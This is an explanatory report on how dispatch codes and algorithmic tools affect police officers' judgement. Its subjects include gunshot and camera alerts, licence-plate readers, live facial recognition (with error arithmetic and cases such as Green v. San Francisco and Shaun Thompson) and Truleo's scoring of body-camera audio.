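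A high-priority code from dispatch made officers about 42 percentage points more likely to code the call as high priority at the scene, according to the Council on Criminal Justice's summary. The effect was strongest for mental health crises, which often leave more room for interpretation than a fight does.

On this evidence, the officer's code is not an independent check on the call-taker's, so agreement between the two does not show that the call-taker's code was right.

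The study measured codes, not force or arrests. Some officers may have kept the existing code to save time, and some scenes may have become more serious because officers arrived with sirens on. An alarmist call-taker may also write more alarming notes, so the 42 points may reflect the whole message and not just the code. A department can look for the same problem by comparing how often each call-taker gives similar calls a high priority. It should also look at those who rarely do, because they may be sending officers into danger unprepared.

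### Software in the dispatch centre

Software is starting to take over parts of this work. In a survey of 740 emergency communications staff, 42% of 911 centres were using, piloting or only evaluating AI (Carey, 2026, *Survey*). Staff wanted AI to begin with routine tasks such as transcription, translation and non-emergency calls.

Several companies sell such tools, and *Reimagining 911* (Peluso, 2026) presents them as a way to relieve overloaded call-takers. In Boulder, Colorado, an Axon-powered agent called Ashley will answer the police non-emergency line, according to *Colo. Police Department to Use AI Assistant for Non-Emergency Calls* (2026). This should leave dispatchers more time for urgent calls, provided the agent recognises an emergency when someone calls the non-emergency line by mistake.

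Axon 911, which Axon built after buying the emergency-call companies Prepared and Carbyne, comes closer to the officer's decision. *Axon Introduces Three New AI Tools During Opening of Axon Week 2026* (2026) describes it as giving dispatchers and officers information from the call before officers arrive. This could reduce the kind of loss of information that occurred in Cleveland. A full transcript of that call would have included "probably fake". A short automatic summary might have kept or dropped those words, depending on what its designers had programmed the software to treat as important.

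Before buying the software, a city can run a few hundred old call recordings through it, mark every place where a caller expressed doubt or was passing on what someone else had seen, and count how many of these warnings also appear in the text that officers would read. It should do the same for its human dispatchers' radio messages, since the software only has to be better than current practice. Vendors' claims are no substitute for this test, and there seems to be no published independent test of how these products affect what police officers do.

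Dispatch software can also recommend which car to send, and patrol-routing software suggests where officers should drive between calls. There is little evidence about how either affects officers' judgement. A recommendation to send the nearest car doesn't describe anybody, so it is less likely to distort what the officer sees. A reviewer should still check whether dispatchers can easily choose someone else, such as an officer with mental health training. Patrol routing is riskier if officers assume that the people on a suggested corner are suspicious.

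Finding out which software a centre uses may take some work. Seattle's fire department used AI to analyse medical 911 calls for more than two years without telling the public, according to EMS1's *Report finds Seattle 911 EMS calls monitored by AI without public disclosure* (2026).

### The Copenhagen trial

The best field evidence on whether dispatchers use a good alert comes from medicine. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomised trial at Copenhagen's emergency medical service. A machine-learning model listened to calls and estimated, every second, the probability that the patient's heart had stopped. When the estimate passed a set level, an alert was randomly either shown on the dispatcher's screen or hidden.

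Over 16 months, the model recognised 85.0% of cardiac arrests, while dispatchers recognised 77.5%, and it was usually faster. But showing dispatchers the alert made little difference. Among the confirmed arrests that the model had flagged and the trial included, dispatchers recognised 93.1% when they saw the alert and 90.5% when they didn't, a gap that could easily be chance. They were no quicker with the alert either.

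Dispatchers had good reason to be sceptical, because more than 80% of the alerts were false. But missing a cardiac arrest can be fatal, which is worse than sending an ambulance unnecessarily. If dispatchers had followed every alert, they would have recognised 54 more cardiac arrests and sent about 1,500 more ambulances at full urgency, or 28 for each extra cardiac arrest recognised. That would have increased urgent dispatches by 2.7%, which many health services would accept.

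The trial can't rule out a modest benefit of up to about seven percentage points. Dispatchers were already catching nine in ten of these cases, so the alert had little room to help. They may also have learnt from the alerts they saw and become better at catching cases on calls that had no alert. In hindsight, the researchers thought they should have trained dispatchers more.

The Copenhagen trial shows that people can also underuse a system, whereas students in the flight-simulator experiments followed most of the false prompts. A low rate of agreement with alerts therefore doesn't prove good judgement. A police department that buys an accurate alert still has to find out whether its dispatchers act on it. It could test this in the same way, by hiding the alert at random for a trial period wherever the old procedure is safe enough to continue.

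### Fresno's threat scores

Police in Fresno, California, tried Beware, software made by Intrado that looked up who was associated with the location of a call and searched commercial and public records about them. According to ABC30, whose reporter watched it in use, the software gave each person a numerical risk score and a green, yellow or red rating. Intrado was reluctant to disclose how it calculated them.

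When a city council member asked for his own rating, the software rated him as no threat but gave his home a yellow, according to ABA Journal's *This high-tech police department trawls social media, license plates*. An officer on the way to that house would have learnt that something was somewhat dangerous, but not what it was, who it concerned or whether that person still lived there, and so could not have checked the rating on arrival.

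The police dropped the colour coding in January 2016 after public criticism. *Fresno PD Drops Color-Coded Threat Assessments* (Hess, 2016) quotes Sergeant Steve Casto, who ran the city's real-time crime centre, as saying "we didn't get that kind of value from that piece". He also defended the aim of giving officers as much information as possible when they were rushing to a scene. That is fair, because officers sometimes go to the door of someone with a history of attacking people, but they can't learn what that history is from a score.

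Dyer and Farmer (2016), in *Actions pertaining to the award of a sole source service contract*, asked the council in March to buy a version without scores, colours or social media posts. It would show only an asterisk beside the name of anyone with a criminal history. The council rejected the contract. Dyer and Carrasco (2016), in *Award a sole source service contract in the amount of $132,000*, tried again in December, this time proposing a log of every search and regular audits. The council postponed the decision.

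The asterisk was an improvement because it referred to a record that somebody could read. But it would have looked the same for a 20-year-old fraud conviction as for a recent shooting, so staff would have had to read the record before warning anyone.

### Applying the experiments to algorithmic messages

Taylor's experiment and Johnson and colleagues' studies tested messages that officers or students had no reason to attribute to software, so the results don't directly show how officers respond to an alert they know came from a machine.

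The findings should apply most closely when the dispatcher doesn't mention the machine. If a dispatcher relays a camera detection as "person with a gun", the officer hears the same words as the officers in Taylor's simulator and has no more reason to doubt them, so the word "gun" is likely to have much the same effect. Taylor's advice to use tactics that give officers more time also applies, because it doesn't depend on whether a person or a machine made the mistake.

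When officers know that an alert came from software, the size of the effect is much harder to predict. They might trust it more than a nervous caller, or ignore it because last week's alerts turned out to be fireworks. In an experiment on predictive policing advice, officers mainly followed advice that matched their own judgement. That habit offers less protection here, because an officer who has just received a call usually hasn't yet formed a judgement to compare with the message.

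Software also makes different mistakes from people. A detector that mistakes a certain kind of bag for a gun will do so wherever it is installed, while a caller who wrongly reports a gun affects only one incident. Dispatchers can't question a detector as they would a caller, but the software can attach the picture or recording that prompted the alert, which callers often can't provide. Cities should require that attachment, though looking at the same picture again is only a partial check.

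### Wording a message to officers

A good message gives its source, how far to trust it, and what nobody knows yet. These examples are illustrative.

| What dispatch knows | Message that hides it | Better message |
|---|---|---|
| A caller saw a pistol but doubts that it is real | "Male pointing a gun at people" | "Caller sees a male pointing a pistol. Caller thinks he's a juvenile and the gun is fake, but isn't sure." |
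| Sensors picked up one bang | "Shots fired" | "Gunshot sensor alert, one sound. No 911 calls. No report of anyone with a gun." |
| Camera software flagged an object | "Person with a weapon" | "Camera software flagged a possible gun. Nobody has checked it. Picture on your screen." |
| A search found an old conviction | "Yellow address" | "A man listed here has a 2009 assault conviction. Unknown if he still lives here." |

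Dispatchers should give the source of a report first because it affects how officers should interpret the rest. They should make clear whether a person saw the weapon, a person is passing on what someone else said, or software detected something. If two reports come from the same alert, the dispatcher should say so, or officers will think one confirms the other.

A department should base the confidence it reports for an alert on its own record of how often similar alerts have led to evidence, not on the detector's score for a single image. Dispatchers don't have time to explain the figures over the radio, so officers need to learn them in training and get the new ones when they change.

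Dispatchers most need to say what they don't know when it concerns a weapon. A dispatcher who hasn't asked whether anyone saw a gun should tell officers that, since they may otherwise guess. Dispatchers also have to pass on any doubt about a claim together with the claim. If they relay "probably fake" without "caller isn't sure", officers may expect a toy and react too slowly to a real gun.

Software alerts should also describe what the software detected and not recommend a response. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* reports an online experiment in which 438 clinicians and 516 other people decided whether to send medical help or the police to a mental health crisis. When a biased system recommended a response, both groups chose the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. When the same kind of system only flagged what it had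 detected, their decisions stayed unbiased. None of the participants was a police officer under pressure, but rewording an alert takes little effort.

Careful wording has limits, because officers will stop noticing "possible" if every message includes it. The false message in Taylor's experiment said only that the man "appeared" to be holding a gun, yet 62% of officers still shot him when he produced a phone. A specific doubt, such as "caller is 100 yards away and isn't sure", may work better than a vague one, but nobody seems to have tested this. A police academy with a simulator could do so by repeating Taylor's experiment with an extra group of officers who hear the same report of a gun along with its source and the caller's doubts.

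## Checking a plate or face match before detaining someone

Officers can check a plate or face match much more easily than a gunshot alert, because the match concerns a particular car or person in front of them. They seldom find out whether a gunshot alert was right, but reading a number plate takes a few seconds, and most drivers carry papers. Yet police have held many innocent people at gunpoint because of wrong matches, sometimes when the car's correct number was in plain view.

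### How the two kinds of match work

A plate reader's software converts a photograph of a plate to text and looks for that text on a list of wanted vehicles, often called a hotlist. The software may misread a character, for example by reading the letter O as a zero. The list can also be wrong if somebody entered the wrong number or never removed an old one.

Faces have no text to look up, so the software converts each passing face into a set of measurements and calculates how similar it is to each face on a watchlist. If the similarity score reaches a threshold, the system issues an alert. Two photographs of the same person never match perfectly, and strangers can look alike, so a higher threshold produces fewer false alerts but misses more wanted people. London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) has used a threshold of 0.64 since 25 July 2024, up from 0.6, according to the High Court's *R (Thompson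 and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (2026). The score measures resemblance, so 0.64 doesn't mean a 64% chance that two pictures show the same person.

### A rare target in a large crowd

In 2023 the National Physical Laboratory, a British measurement institute, tested the Met's software on footage from real deployments. With a threshold of 0.6 and 10,000 people on the watchlist, the software wrongly matched about one passer-by in 6,000.

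Suppose 60,000 people pass the cameras, five of them are on the list, and the software recognises four of those five. These numbers are illustrative, except for the false-match rate.

- Correct alerts: 4
- False alerts: 60,000 ÷ 6,000 = 10
- Precision: 4 ÷ (4 + 10) = 29%

More than two-thirds of the alerts would be wrong, although the software handled 99.98% of the crowd correctly. If 50 listed people had walked past instead of five, the software would have produced 40 correct alerts and still about ten false ones, so 80% of its alerts would have been correct. An officer's trust in an alert should therefore depend on how many listed people are likely to walk past, as well as on the software.

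A shorter list also helps, if the police choose it well. With 1,000 people on the list, the laboratory found about one false match in 60,000. Police who removed 9,000 people unlikely to visit the area, and kept the five who did, would get four correct alerts and one false alert. Removing 9,000 people at random would not improve precision, because it would also remove most of the five.

The results of live face matching depend heavily on the crowd being scanned. British Transport Police tried it at some of London's busiest stations in 2026. *1 false alert, 0 matches* (Big Brother Watch, 2026) reports that by June they had scanned over 330,000 faces, with one false alert and no correct ones. *Fraser Sampson questions British Transport Police Facial Recognition In London trial* (Carter, 2026) reports that the trial ended in September after more than half a million faces, still with one false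 alert and no arrests.

Between January and early September 2024, the Met had one false alert for every 33,435 faces, about 15 times the transport police's rate. But only 2.1% of the Met's alerts were false. Together, these figures imply roughly one alert for every 700 people who passed. One false alert is too few to estimate the transport police's error rate well, but a department can have a very low false-match rate and still send its officers no useful alerts.

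The same arithmetic applies to plates. Flock Safety, the leading American supplier of plate readers, claims its cameras accurately capture 93 of every 100 plates. The Institute for Justice's *Dozens of Innocent Motorists Have Been Pulled Over, Detained at Gunpoint* (2026) calculates that this would produce well over a billion inaccurate reads a month. The institute is a law firm that represents residents suing two cities over their cameras. But most of these misreads do no harm, because the wrong number isn't on any list.

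But wanted cars are rare too. Police in Roseville, California, received 1,427 Flock alerts over two years for cars supposedly stolen or used in a felony, and the cameras had misread the plate in 71% of them. That figure comes from the police department's own analysis, according to Red Banyan's *Did Flock misread license plates in 71% of police alerts?*

Roseville's result, in which 71% of alerts were false, is compatible with the company's claim of 93% accuracy. Suppose a million plates pass, 20 of them wanted. A plate reader that gets 93% right produces about 19 correct alerts and 70,000 misreads. If one misread in 1,500 happens to match a listed number, there are also about 47 false alerts, or 71% of the total. I chose the 20 and the 1,500 to reproduce Roseville's result, so the example shows only that both percentages can be true.

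Buyers also need to know what a supplier means by a misread. The City of Seattle counts a misread only when the wrong number initially registers as a hotlist match, so its misreads would be a tiny fraction of the reading errors that Flock's percentage allows for.

### What an officer can check in seconds

| Check | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Read every character on the actual plate | A misread letter or digit | A correctly read number that should not be on the list, or that belongs to another state |
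| Compare the state, make, model and colour | The same number issued by two states, and many misreads | An out-of-date entry for the right car |
| Ask the agency that made the entry whether it is current | A recovered car, or a number somebody typed in wrongly | A mistake that the agency hasn't noticed |
| Ask for identification | A face match to the wrong person, or an owner driving their own recovered car | False papers, and people who have none with them |

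The officer can usually do the first two checks from the patrol car before stopping anyone. These count as verification because the officer is checking the vehicle itself. Looking again at the camera's photograph is a weaker check, especially if the picture is blurred, though it may be enough to expose a clear misread. Officers also have to read the state on the plate themselves. In *The $7.5 Billion Death Trap*, Da Costa cites a 2021 test in which Flock cameras got the state wrong about 10% of the time.

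Thieves sometimes put stolen plates on a different vehicle, so a mismatch between the car and the list entry doesn't rule out a crime. It is only a reason for the officer to find out more, usually starting with whether the plate was misread.

Confirming the entry takes longer, because only the agency that made it can tell whether it should still be on the hotlist. Running the number through the same list again shows only that the number is listed. For records in the FBI's national database, American police use a procedure called hit confirmation, in which the agency that made the entry should answer urgent requests within ten minutes. An officer may reasonably follow the car while waiting. A department's own list may have no such procedure.

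Unlike the other checks, checking identification requires the officer to approach someone, so it can prevent a wrongful arrest but not a wrongful stop. For face matches it is often the only good check, because an officer who compares the two pictures is looking at the same resemblance that triggered the alert.

The plate checks don't help if the police never had a plate number. Flock's software can also search for a car by its make, model and colour. In 2025, San Diego officers used it to look for a red Alfa Romeo after an attempted carjacking. They arrested three people in a different red Alfa Romeo, which had been five miles away during the attempted carjacking. One passenger spent nearly a month in jail.

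### *Green v. City and County of San Francisco*

The leading American case on checking a plate alert is *Denise Green v. City and County of San Francisco* (Sessions, 2014), from the federal appeals court for the western states. Late on 30 March 2009, Green, a 47-year-old with no criminal record, drove her burgundy Lexus past a police car with a plate reader. The software misread a 3 on her plate as a 7, and the resulting number was on the list of stolen vehicles.

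The two officers in that car had a suspect in custody and couldn't follow her. Their photograph was too dark to read, and they had not seen the plate themselves. One of them, Officer Alberto Esparza, radioed the number and described a dark Lexus. Dispatch replied that the number was wanted and belonged to a grey GMC truck.

Sergeant Ja Han Kim heard all this and saw Green's car pass. He saw that the first three characters of her plate matched but never read the rest, even when he was stopped directly behind her at a red light. After other officers arrived, he pulled her over. At least four officers drew their guns. Kim handcuffed Green while she was on her knees, and officers searched her and the car. Kim then ran her full plate, which showed that the Lexus was hers and that nobody had reported it stolen. By her account, the stop lasted 18 to 20 minutes.

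San Francisco police trained officers to read the plate themselves and confirm that the number was wanted before making a stop. Esparza had confirmed that the number was wanted, but nobody had read the plate. The department had no rule about whether the officer with the camera or the officer making the stop should read it. Kim apparently assumed that Esparza had, although Esparza had never said so.

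Everyone in the case accepted that an unconfirmed plate alert is not enough for reasonable suspicion. They disagreed about whether Kim could rely on Esparza's silence. A lower court found that doing so was a reasonable mistake and dismissed the case, but the appeals judges said a jury should decide. Officers may generally rely on what colleagues tell them, but Kim had no statement to rely on. The judges also thought the grey truck gave Kim a reason to look again.

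The city argued that the mismatch made Green look more suspicious, since criminals swap plates. That is possible in principle, but Kim knew the mismatch could mean either a swapped plate or a misread, and he could have found out which by reading four more characters. He admitted that he would have had no grounds for the stop if he had read the whole plate.

A department can assign the job of reading the plate to whoever operates the camera, provided that its officers know this and the operator reports having done it. The court did not hold that the officer making the stop must always read the plate. Some policies also let officers skip a check in some situations. The International Association of Chiefs of Police's 2010 model policy told officers to read the plate before a stop, but to check the number's current status only "when circumstances allow". An auditor should look for a record of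 who did each check and when.

The judges considered the guns separately and said a jury could find that driving a supposedly stolen car did not by itself make Green dangerous. Even a correct plate match gives officers little information about the driver.

### The Aurora stop and recent Flock errors

On 2 August 2020, police in Aurora, Colorado, ordered Brittney Gilliam and four girls, the youngest aged six, out of their car at gunpoint and made them lie face down in a car park. Officers handcuffed Gilliam and two of the girls.

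The Institute for Justice lists this as a misread, but news reports at the time said that Gilliam's Colorado plate had the same number as a stolen motorcycle from Montana. If so, an officer who read every character would have found a perfect match. Only the state and the type of vehicle showed the mistake, and a family car is easy to tell from a motorcycle. Police said that the car itself had been reported stolen earlier that year, which may have added to the confusion.

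Misreads have continued with newer cameras. In April 2024 a Flock camera in Toledo, Ohio, misread a 7 as a 2. Officers held the driver at gunpoint, set a police dog on him and kept him in jail for several hours. In February 2026 a camera in Sherwood, Arkansas, misread one digit, and officers handcuffed a couple while their six-week-old baby was alone in the back of the car. The officer who made the stop had not noticed that the numbers differed, according to Carscoops.

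The institute's list of American errors had reached 37 entries by September 2026. In nearly two-thirds of the cases it analysed, officers discovered the mistake only after pointing guns at someone. Reporters and lawyers are more likely to hear of those cases than of a polite two-minute stop, so the true share is probably lower. The list is more useful for showing why errors happen. Camera misreads caused only about a third of them, and people caused the rest by entering the wrong information or misunderstanding what the system showed.

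### Correct reads of an out-of-date list

The Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Department's ALPR System and Use in the Field* (2026) gives a better idea of how common list errors are. It examined alerts from patrol car cameras during August and September 2025. Officers recovered stolen vehicles after 337 alerts. After another 161, they confirmed that the plate matched the list but found that the car was not stolen.

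So in about a third of these 498 cases, an officer who had read the plate carefully would still have taken the driver for a car thief. In Oak Park, Illinois, where an oversight board published regular figures, police typically released the driver because of a data problem in a third or more of the stops that followed Flock alerts. Neither figure is a precise error rate, because the Los Angeles auditors found that the department did not fully record what officers did after an alert.

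404 Media's *LAPD Regularly Pulled Over Innocent People* describes all 161 cases as traffic stops, but the inspector general's summary gives only the number of alerts, not how many led to a stop. The article also quotes the audit's explanation that officers who stop a listed car often call for backup, a supervisor and air support, and order the driver out. The police department blamed other agencies and owners for delays in reporting that cars were no longer missing. That may well be true, but such delays are also a reason for officers to call the other agency before detaining the driver.

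Police took no action on 4,575 of the 5,911 plates that produced alerts. Officers may have judged those alerts unimportant, or may have been busy. Without recorded reasons, the figure is not evidence that officers judged the alerts carefully.

A stop doesn't correct the list either, so an outdated alert can lead to another one. In August 2026, police near Milwaukee stopped Amber Newell at gunpoint twice in a week because an alert linked her car to a murder. Milwaukee police said the alert should have been removed days earlier but a staff member never cleared it, according to Fstoppers' *A Flock Camera Flagged Her Car in a Homicide by Mistake*. An officer who discovers a bad entry needs to be able to suspend it from the roadside, or at least call someone who can.

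It can be hard to tell afterwards which kind of error occurred. In June 2026, police in Plymouth, Minnesota, surrounded Joel Feder, a motoring journalist who was testing a Range Rover. FOX 9's *Flock camera error leads to Minnesota car reviewer being swarmed by cops* attributes this to the camera, while 404 Media says that a police department in California had entered the plate as stolen. Reading the plate would have helped if the camera had misread it, but not if the plate itself had been entered as stolen.

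### The first London trials

Officers have less time to check a live face match, because the person is walking and may disappear into a crowd. There is also no number on display to compare with the alert. The best observations of how officers handle this come from the Met's early trials. Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex attended six of them between June 2018 and February 2019, and analysed 42 alerts in their *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial of Live Facial Recognition Technology* (2019).

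| What happened after the alert | Number |
|---|---|
| Officers compared the images and rejected the match | 16 |
| Officers accepted the match but lost the person in the crowd | 4 |
| Officers stopped the person and found that the match was wrong | 14 |
| Officers stopped the person and found that the match was right | 8 |

Only eight of the 42 alerts (19%) were definitely correct. The Met preferred to divide its errors by the number of faces scanned, which gave an error rate of about 0.1%. Both figures can be accurate, as the crowd example shows, but an officer who has just received an alert needs the 19% figure.

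The officers rejected 16 alerts, so they were not merely following the software. If all 16 were wrong, officers stopped people after 14 of 30 wrong alerts, or 47%, and after all eight alerts known to be right. Judged by how differently officers acted on right and wrong alerts, this oversight was real but fairly weak. The 47% is uncertain because nobody checked the identities of the people officers let pass.

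Fussey and Murray described a presumption to intervene, meaning that officers tended to treat an alert as something to act on. In *"Assisted" Facial Recognition and the Reinvention of Suspicion and Discretion in Digital Policing* (2021), which also draws on trials in South Wales, Fussey, Bethan Davies and Martin Innes argue that police and the technology influence each other. Police decide whom to put on a watchlist and whether to act on a match, so the technology depends on their discretion. But an alert also directs their suspicion towards someone they might otherwise never have noticed, and makes that suspicion seem justified.

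Taylor's simulator experiment suggests how this could affect the check. Officers who expected a gun were much more likely to mistake a phone for one. An officer who expects a wanted man may likewise think a similar face looks even more like his. That is an inference from a different task, but a department could easily test it by giving officers pairs of faces with and without the label "match".

### The Met's current figures

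The Met's alerts are now far more accurate. Between September 2024 and September 2025, its live deployments led to 962 arrests and wrongly flagged ten people, according to the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*. Even if these were the only alerts, about 99% were right. For all of 2025, the Metropolitan Police reports 12 false alerts from more than three million faces, and by April 2026 it had made more than 2,100 arrests in total.

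The system wrongly flagged ten people. Officers approached six of them and arrested none, whereas they arrested hundreds of people after correct alerts. The decision to arrest therefore clearly depended on something besides the alert, while the decision to approach someone depended on the alert much more, so officers' oversight looks weaker at that earlier stage.

Under the Met's policy, as the High Court quotes it, an alert must not lead automatically to an approach, but "the general expectation" is that officers will engage with the person. An alert alone is not sufficient grounds for arrest, search or detention, and officers should make further enquiries first. The alert is therefore close to a directive to speak to the person, but only one piece of evidence for an arrest. Expecting officers to walk over and ask a question seems defensible now that precision is around 99%, though it would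 not have been in 2019.

Eight of the ten people wrongly flagged were black. Ten is a small number, but this is unlikely to be chance. Even if four in ten passers-by had been black, eight or more of the ten would be black only about 1% of the time. According to the Met's evidence in court, the laboratory's tests found no statistically significant difference by race at a threshold of 0.6. The watchlist may explain the disparity. If black people make up a large part of it, a black passer-by could be mistaken for more of the people listed, even when the software is equally accurate for everyone. The Met could examine this by publishing the make-up of its lists alongside its false alerts.

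The Met has also begun mounting cameras on street furniture such as lamp posts, with staff monitoring them remotely and officers nearby. During a six-month pilot in Croydon, over 470,000 people passed these cameras and police made 173 arrests, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). The Met planned to extend them to the West End and Soho by the end of 2026. Crowds there will include many more visitors, so precision could fall even if the software and watchlist stay the same.

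### The case of Shaun Thompson

On 23 February 2024, Shaun Thompson, a black man, walked past the Met's facial recognition cameras near London Bridge. The system matched him to his brother, who was on the watchlist. A court had issued a warrant for the brother's arrest for breaching bail, after an allegation that he had seriously injured Thompson.

Officers stopped Thompson and asked him to prove who he was. When he declined to give fingerprints, they threatened to arrest him, according to the High Court's summary of the ruling, *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026). They let him go after looking at police records on his brother and a picture of Thompson's passport on his phone.

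Comparing the two faces more carefully would probably not have helped, because the brothers looked alike. The records and the passport worked because they came from outside the face-matching system. But the officers put much of the burden of proof on the misidentified man. Refusing to give fingerprints doesn't make a match more likely to be right, since innocent people may also refuse. Officers could have opened the brother's record as soon as the alert arrived and looked for anything that distinguished the brothers.

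Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, challenged the Met's policy in court. On 21 April 2026, two judges dismissed the claim. They found that the policy set clear enough limits on why and where the Met uses the cameras and whom it puts on its watchlists, so these decisions do not depend on an individual officer's whim.

The ruling is narrower than the Met's commissioner, Sir Mark Rowley, suggested when he welcomed it as confirmation that the force was acting lawfully. The judges reviewed a policy that the Met adopted in September 2024, seven months after officers stopped Thompson. The claimants did not argue that the policy was disproportionate, and the judges said that the merits of the technology were not their concern. The judges were not asked to decide whether the officers at London Bridge had checked the match properly.

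### What reaches the officer

Even when police forces use similar software, their officers' roles can differ greatly depending on who sees a match first and what officers may do about it.

| Deployment | What the officer receives | Who checks it first |
|---|---|---|
| London | An alert with images to compare, at a planned operation | Officers trained for the task |
| New Orleans, until April 2025 | An alert on a phone during ordinary duty | Nobody, unless the officer does |
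| Edmonton, December 2025 | Nothing during the shift | Staff, afterwards |
| US immigration agents | The result of a search that the agent asked for | Nobody, unless the agent does |

In New Orleans, a private non-profit called Project NOLA ran more than 200 cameras that searched for faces on a watchlist and sent alerts to officers' phones through an app. The Washington Post revealed the practice in May 2025. A 2022 city ordinance allowed police to use face matching only to look for particular suspects in serious cases, and required trained examiners at a state centre to review the images. The live alerts bypassed those examiners. Police superintendent Anne Kirkpatrick had paused the alerts in April while the department reviewed whether they were lawful.

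An officer who gets such an alert on patrol has little more than a name, a place and a picture on a small screen. London's officers at least know they are there to assess matches, and they have colleagues on hand to help. New Orleans had written a sensible check into law, but the alerts reached officers without passing through it, and a reviewer would not have found this by reading the ordinance.

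Police in Edmonton, Canada, took the opposite approach when they tested face matching on Axon body cameras in December 2025. The watchlist had about 7,000 people on it. Most were there because police had marked them as potentially dangerous, and around 700 had warrants for serious crimes. About 50 officers wore the cameras, but they received no live alerts, and staff examined the matches later. (Other body-camera software raises its own problems, such as errors in written reports.)

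Testing without live alerts is a good way to begin, because a department can count the false matches before any of them affects anyone. The Copenhagen trial was similar, in that researchers hid some alerts from dispatchers. But such a test can't show how officers would react to live alerts. That matters especially for this list, because a match to someone marked as dangerous would usually give an officer no grounds to detain them but could make the officer quicker to reach for a weapon.

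American immigration agents use an app called Mobile Fortify. An agent photographs someone's face, and the app sends the picture to a government service that ordinarily checks travellers crossing the border. If the service finds no match, the agent can photograph the person's fingerprints, according to a privacy document summarised by the Immigration Policy Tracking Project. The agent has already chosen whom to scan, so the app doesn't create the first suspicion, but its result may determine what happens next.

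Searching a very large collection of photographs makes false matches more likely unless the threshold is much stricter. In the laboratory's tests of the Met's software, a list ten times as long produced about ten times as many false matches. If that pattern continued, a search of ten million faces at the same threshold would wrongly match about one person in six. Mobile Fortify uses different software and settings, so this is not an estimate of its accuracy, but it shows why a good result on a short watchlist is weak evidence of accuracy on a national database. The advocacy group Just Futures Law (2026) points out that national databases may also hold wrong information about a person the app has identified correctly.

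Bennie Thompson, then the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, said Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) officials had nevertheless called an apparent match in the app a "definitive" determination of someone's status. By his account, reported by Common Dreams, they also said an officer may ignore proof of citizenship, even a birth certificate, if the app identifies the person as a foreigner.

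Agents have reason to examine a birth certificate carefully, since it can be false or belong to somebody else, but the app can also be wrong. In Oregon, it gave two different names for the same detained woman, and neither was hers, according to a border official's testimony reported in 404 Media's *ICE’s Facial Recognition App Misidentified a Woman. Twice*. An agent who stopped after the first search would have seen only one name, with no conflicting result to suggest it was wrong.

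Documents cleared Shaun Thompson in London. If immigration agents may disregard documents whenever they conflict with the app's result, they can ignore the evidence most likely to expose a wrong match, and an agent who does so provides only nominal oversight. The public account of this rule comes from what officials told members of Congress, so anyone reviewing the app should ask for the written instructions to agents and the number of times an agent has released someone despite a match.

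## Assessing software that analyses officers' body cameras

Gunshot sensors, plate readers and face matching give officers information about other people, but body-camera software can also analyse the officer. A department can use it to score how an officer spoke to a driver, to answer the officer's questions about the rules, or to raise an alert during an encounter. One company may sell all three functions together, but they affect the officer's discretion at different moments and need to be assessed separately.

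| Use | When the officer hears from it | Effect on discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring recordings | Afterwards, directly or through a supervisor | The officer may choose words with the score in mind, before anyone gives an instruction |
| Answering questions | When the officer asks | The officer decides whether to ask, but may treat the answer as an order |
| Live alerts | During the encounter, without asking | The alert directs the officer's attention, or brings in other people |

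### How a recording becomes a score

Most of the research on scoring concerns Truleo, a Chicago company whose software came on the market in 2021. MIT Technology Review's *AI was supposed to make police bodycams better. What happened?* (2024) explains that such programs use speech recognition to make a rough transcript, correct it with language software, and then search the text for particular words and patterns. Truleo analyses only the audio, so it may miss an officer shoving somebody without speaking.

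Truleo gives encounters a professionalism rating. Swearing, insults and threats lower it, and explanations raise it. Officers get credit for using more than 25 words to explain something, according to NHPR's *Human reviewers can't keep up with police bodycam videos* (2024). Supervisors can also choose words or events to be told about. In Castle Shannon, Pennsylvania, which has 14 officers, the police chief gets an email at six every evening listing incidents to check. The department's required spot checks had covered only about 1% of its recordings.

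Even those checks may not be representative. Ian Adams, a criminologist and former police officer who has led trials of Truleo, told Asher in the podcast interview *Policing in the Age of AI with Ian Adams* that a busy sergeant who has to review five videos a week will probably not pick the six-hour standoff. Software that analyses every recording does not depend on which videos the sergeant picks.

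It also reduces the privacy that Lipsky saw as a source of officers' discretion, since sergeants depend less on an officer's own account. Few people will regret this if the officer was using that privacy to insult drivers. But whoever wrote the 25-word rule has also set a small policy on how officers should talk, much as Bovens and Zouridis expected system designers to do.

The rating covers how an officer speaks during a stop but not whether the stop was justified. An officer could pull over the wrong car because he never read its plate, explain the alert courteously and at length, and still score very well. A high score is therefore no evidence that an officer checked an alert.

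### The Truleo trials

The best evidence that scoring changes behaviour comes from two randomised trials, one in the police department of Aurora, Colorado, and one in the sheriff's office of Richland County, South Carolina (Adams, McLean and Alpert, 2026, *Improving police behavior through artificial intelligence*). The researchers registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick out a flattering result afterwards.

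Officers were randomly assigned to one of three groups. The first carried on as usual. Officers in the second could see Truleo's assessment of their own recordings, usually by the next shift. In the third, a supervisor received the assessment and passed it on.

| Agency | Officers in the trial | Main reported change |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora, under a consent decree | 220 | 57% less profanity, insults, threats and inappropriate language |
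| Richland County, with no outside oversight | 180 | 82% more highly professional behaviour |

The Aurora percentage comes from an executive summary that The Denver Post obtained and reported on in *Aurora police ended AI review of body cameras*, and the Richland one comes from a press release about the trials. Both are relative changes, so their importance depends on how common the behaviour was beforehand. A 57% fall could be a drop from 20 bad recordings in every 1,000 to about nine, or from two to about one.

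Adams and colleagues call their findings "mixed but positive". Bad language fell significantly in Aurora, while in Richland the improvement came at the top of the scale. Aurora was under a consent decree, a court-enforced agreement to reform. The researchers suggest that its officers were therefore under pressure to stop behaving badly, whereas Richland's worked in a stable agency and could concentrate on doing better. That is plausible, but the two agencies differ in many other ways. Richland's deputies may have sworn less to begin with, leaving little for the software to reduce.

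Adams told Asher that highly professional behaviour rose more when officers saw the software's results themselves, while bad behaviour fell more when the results went through a supervisor. A department therefore has to decide what it wants from the software before it decides who should see the scores.

Aurora stopped using Truleo in March, apparently of 2024, when its one-year, $250,000 contract ended. The results were published months later, so they did not prompt the decision. The original purchase is not good evidence for the software either, because the interim chief who promoted it, Art Acevedo, had previously worked for Truleo, according to CBS News' *Aurora Police Department getting new AI system to review bodycam footage*. He said the discussions began before he arrived.

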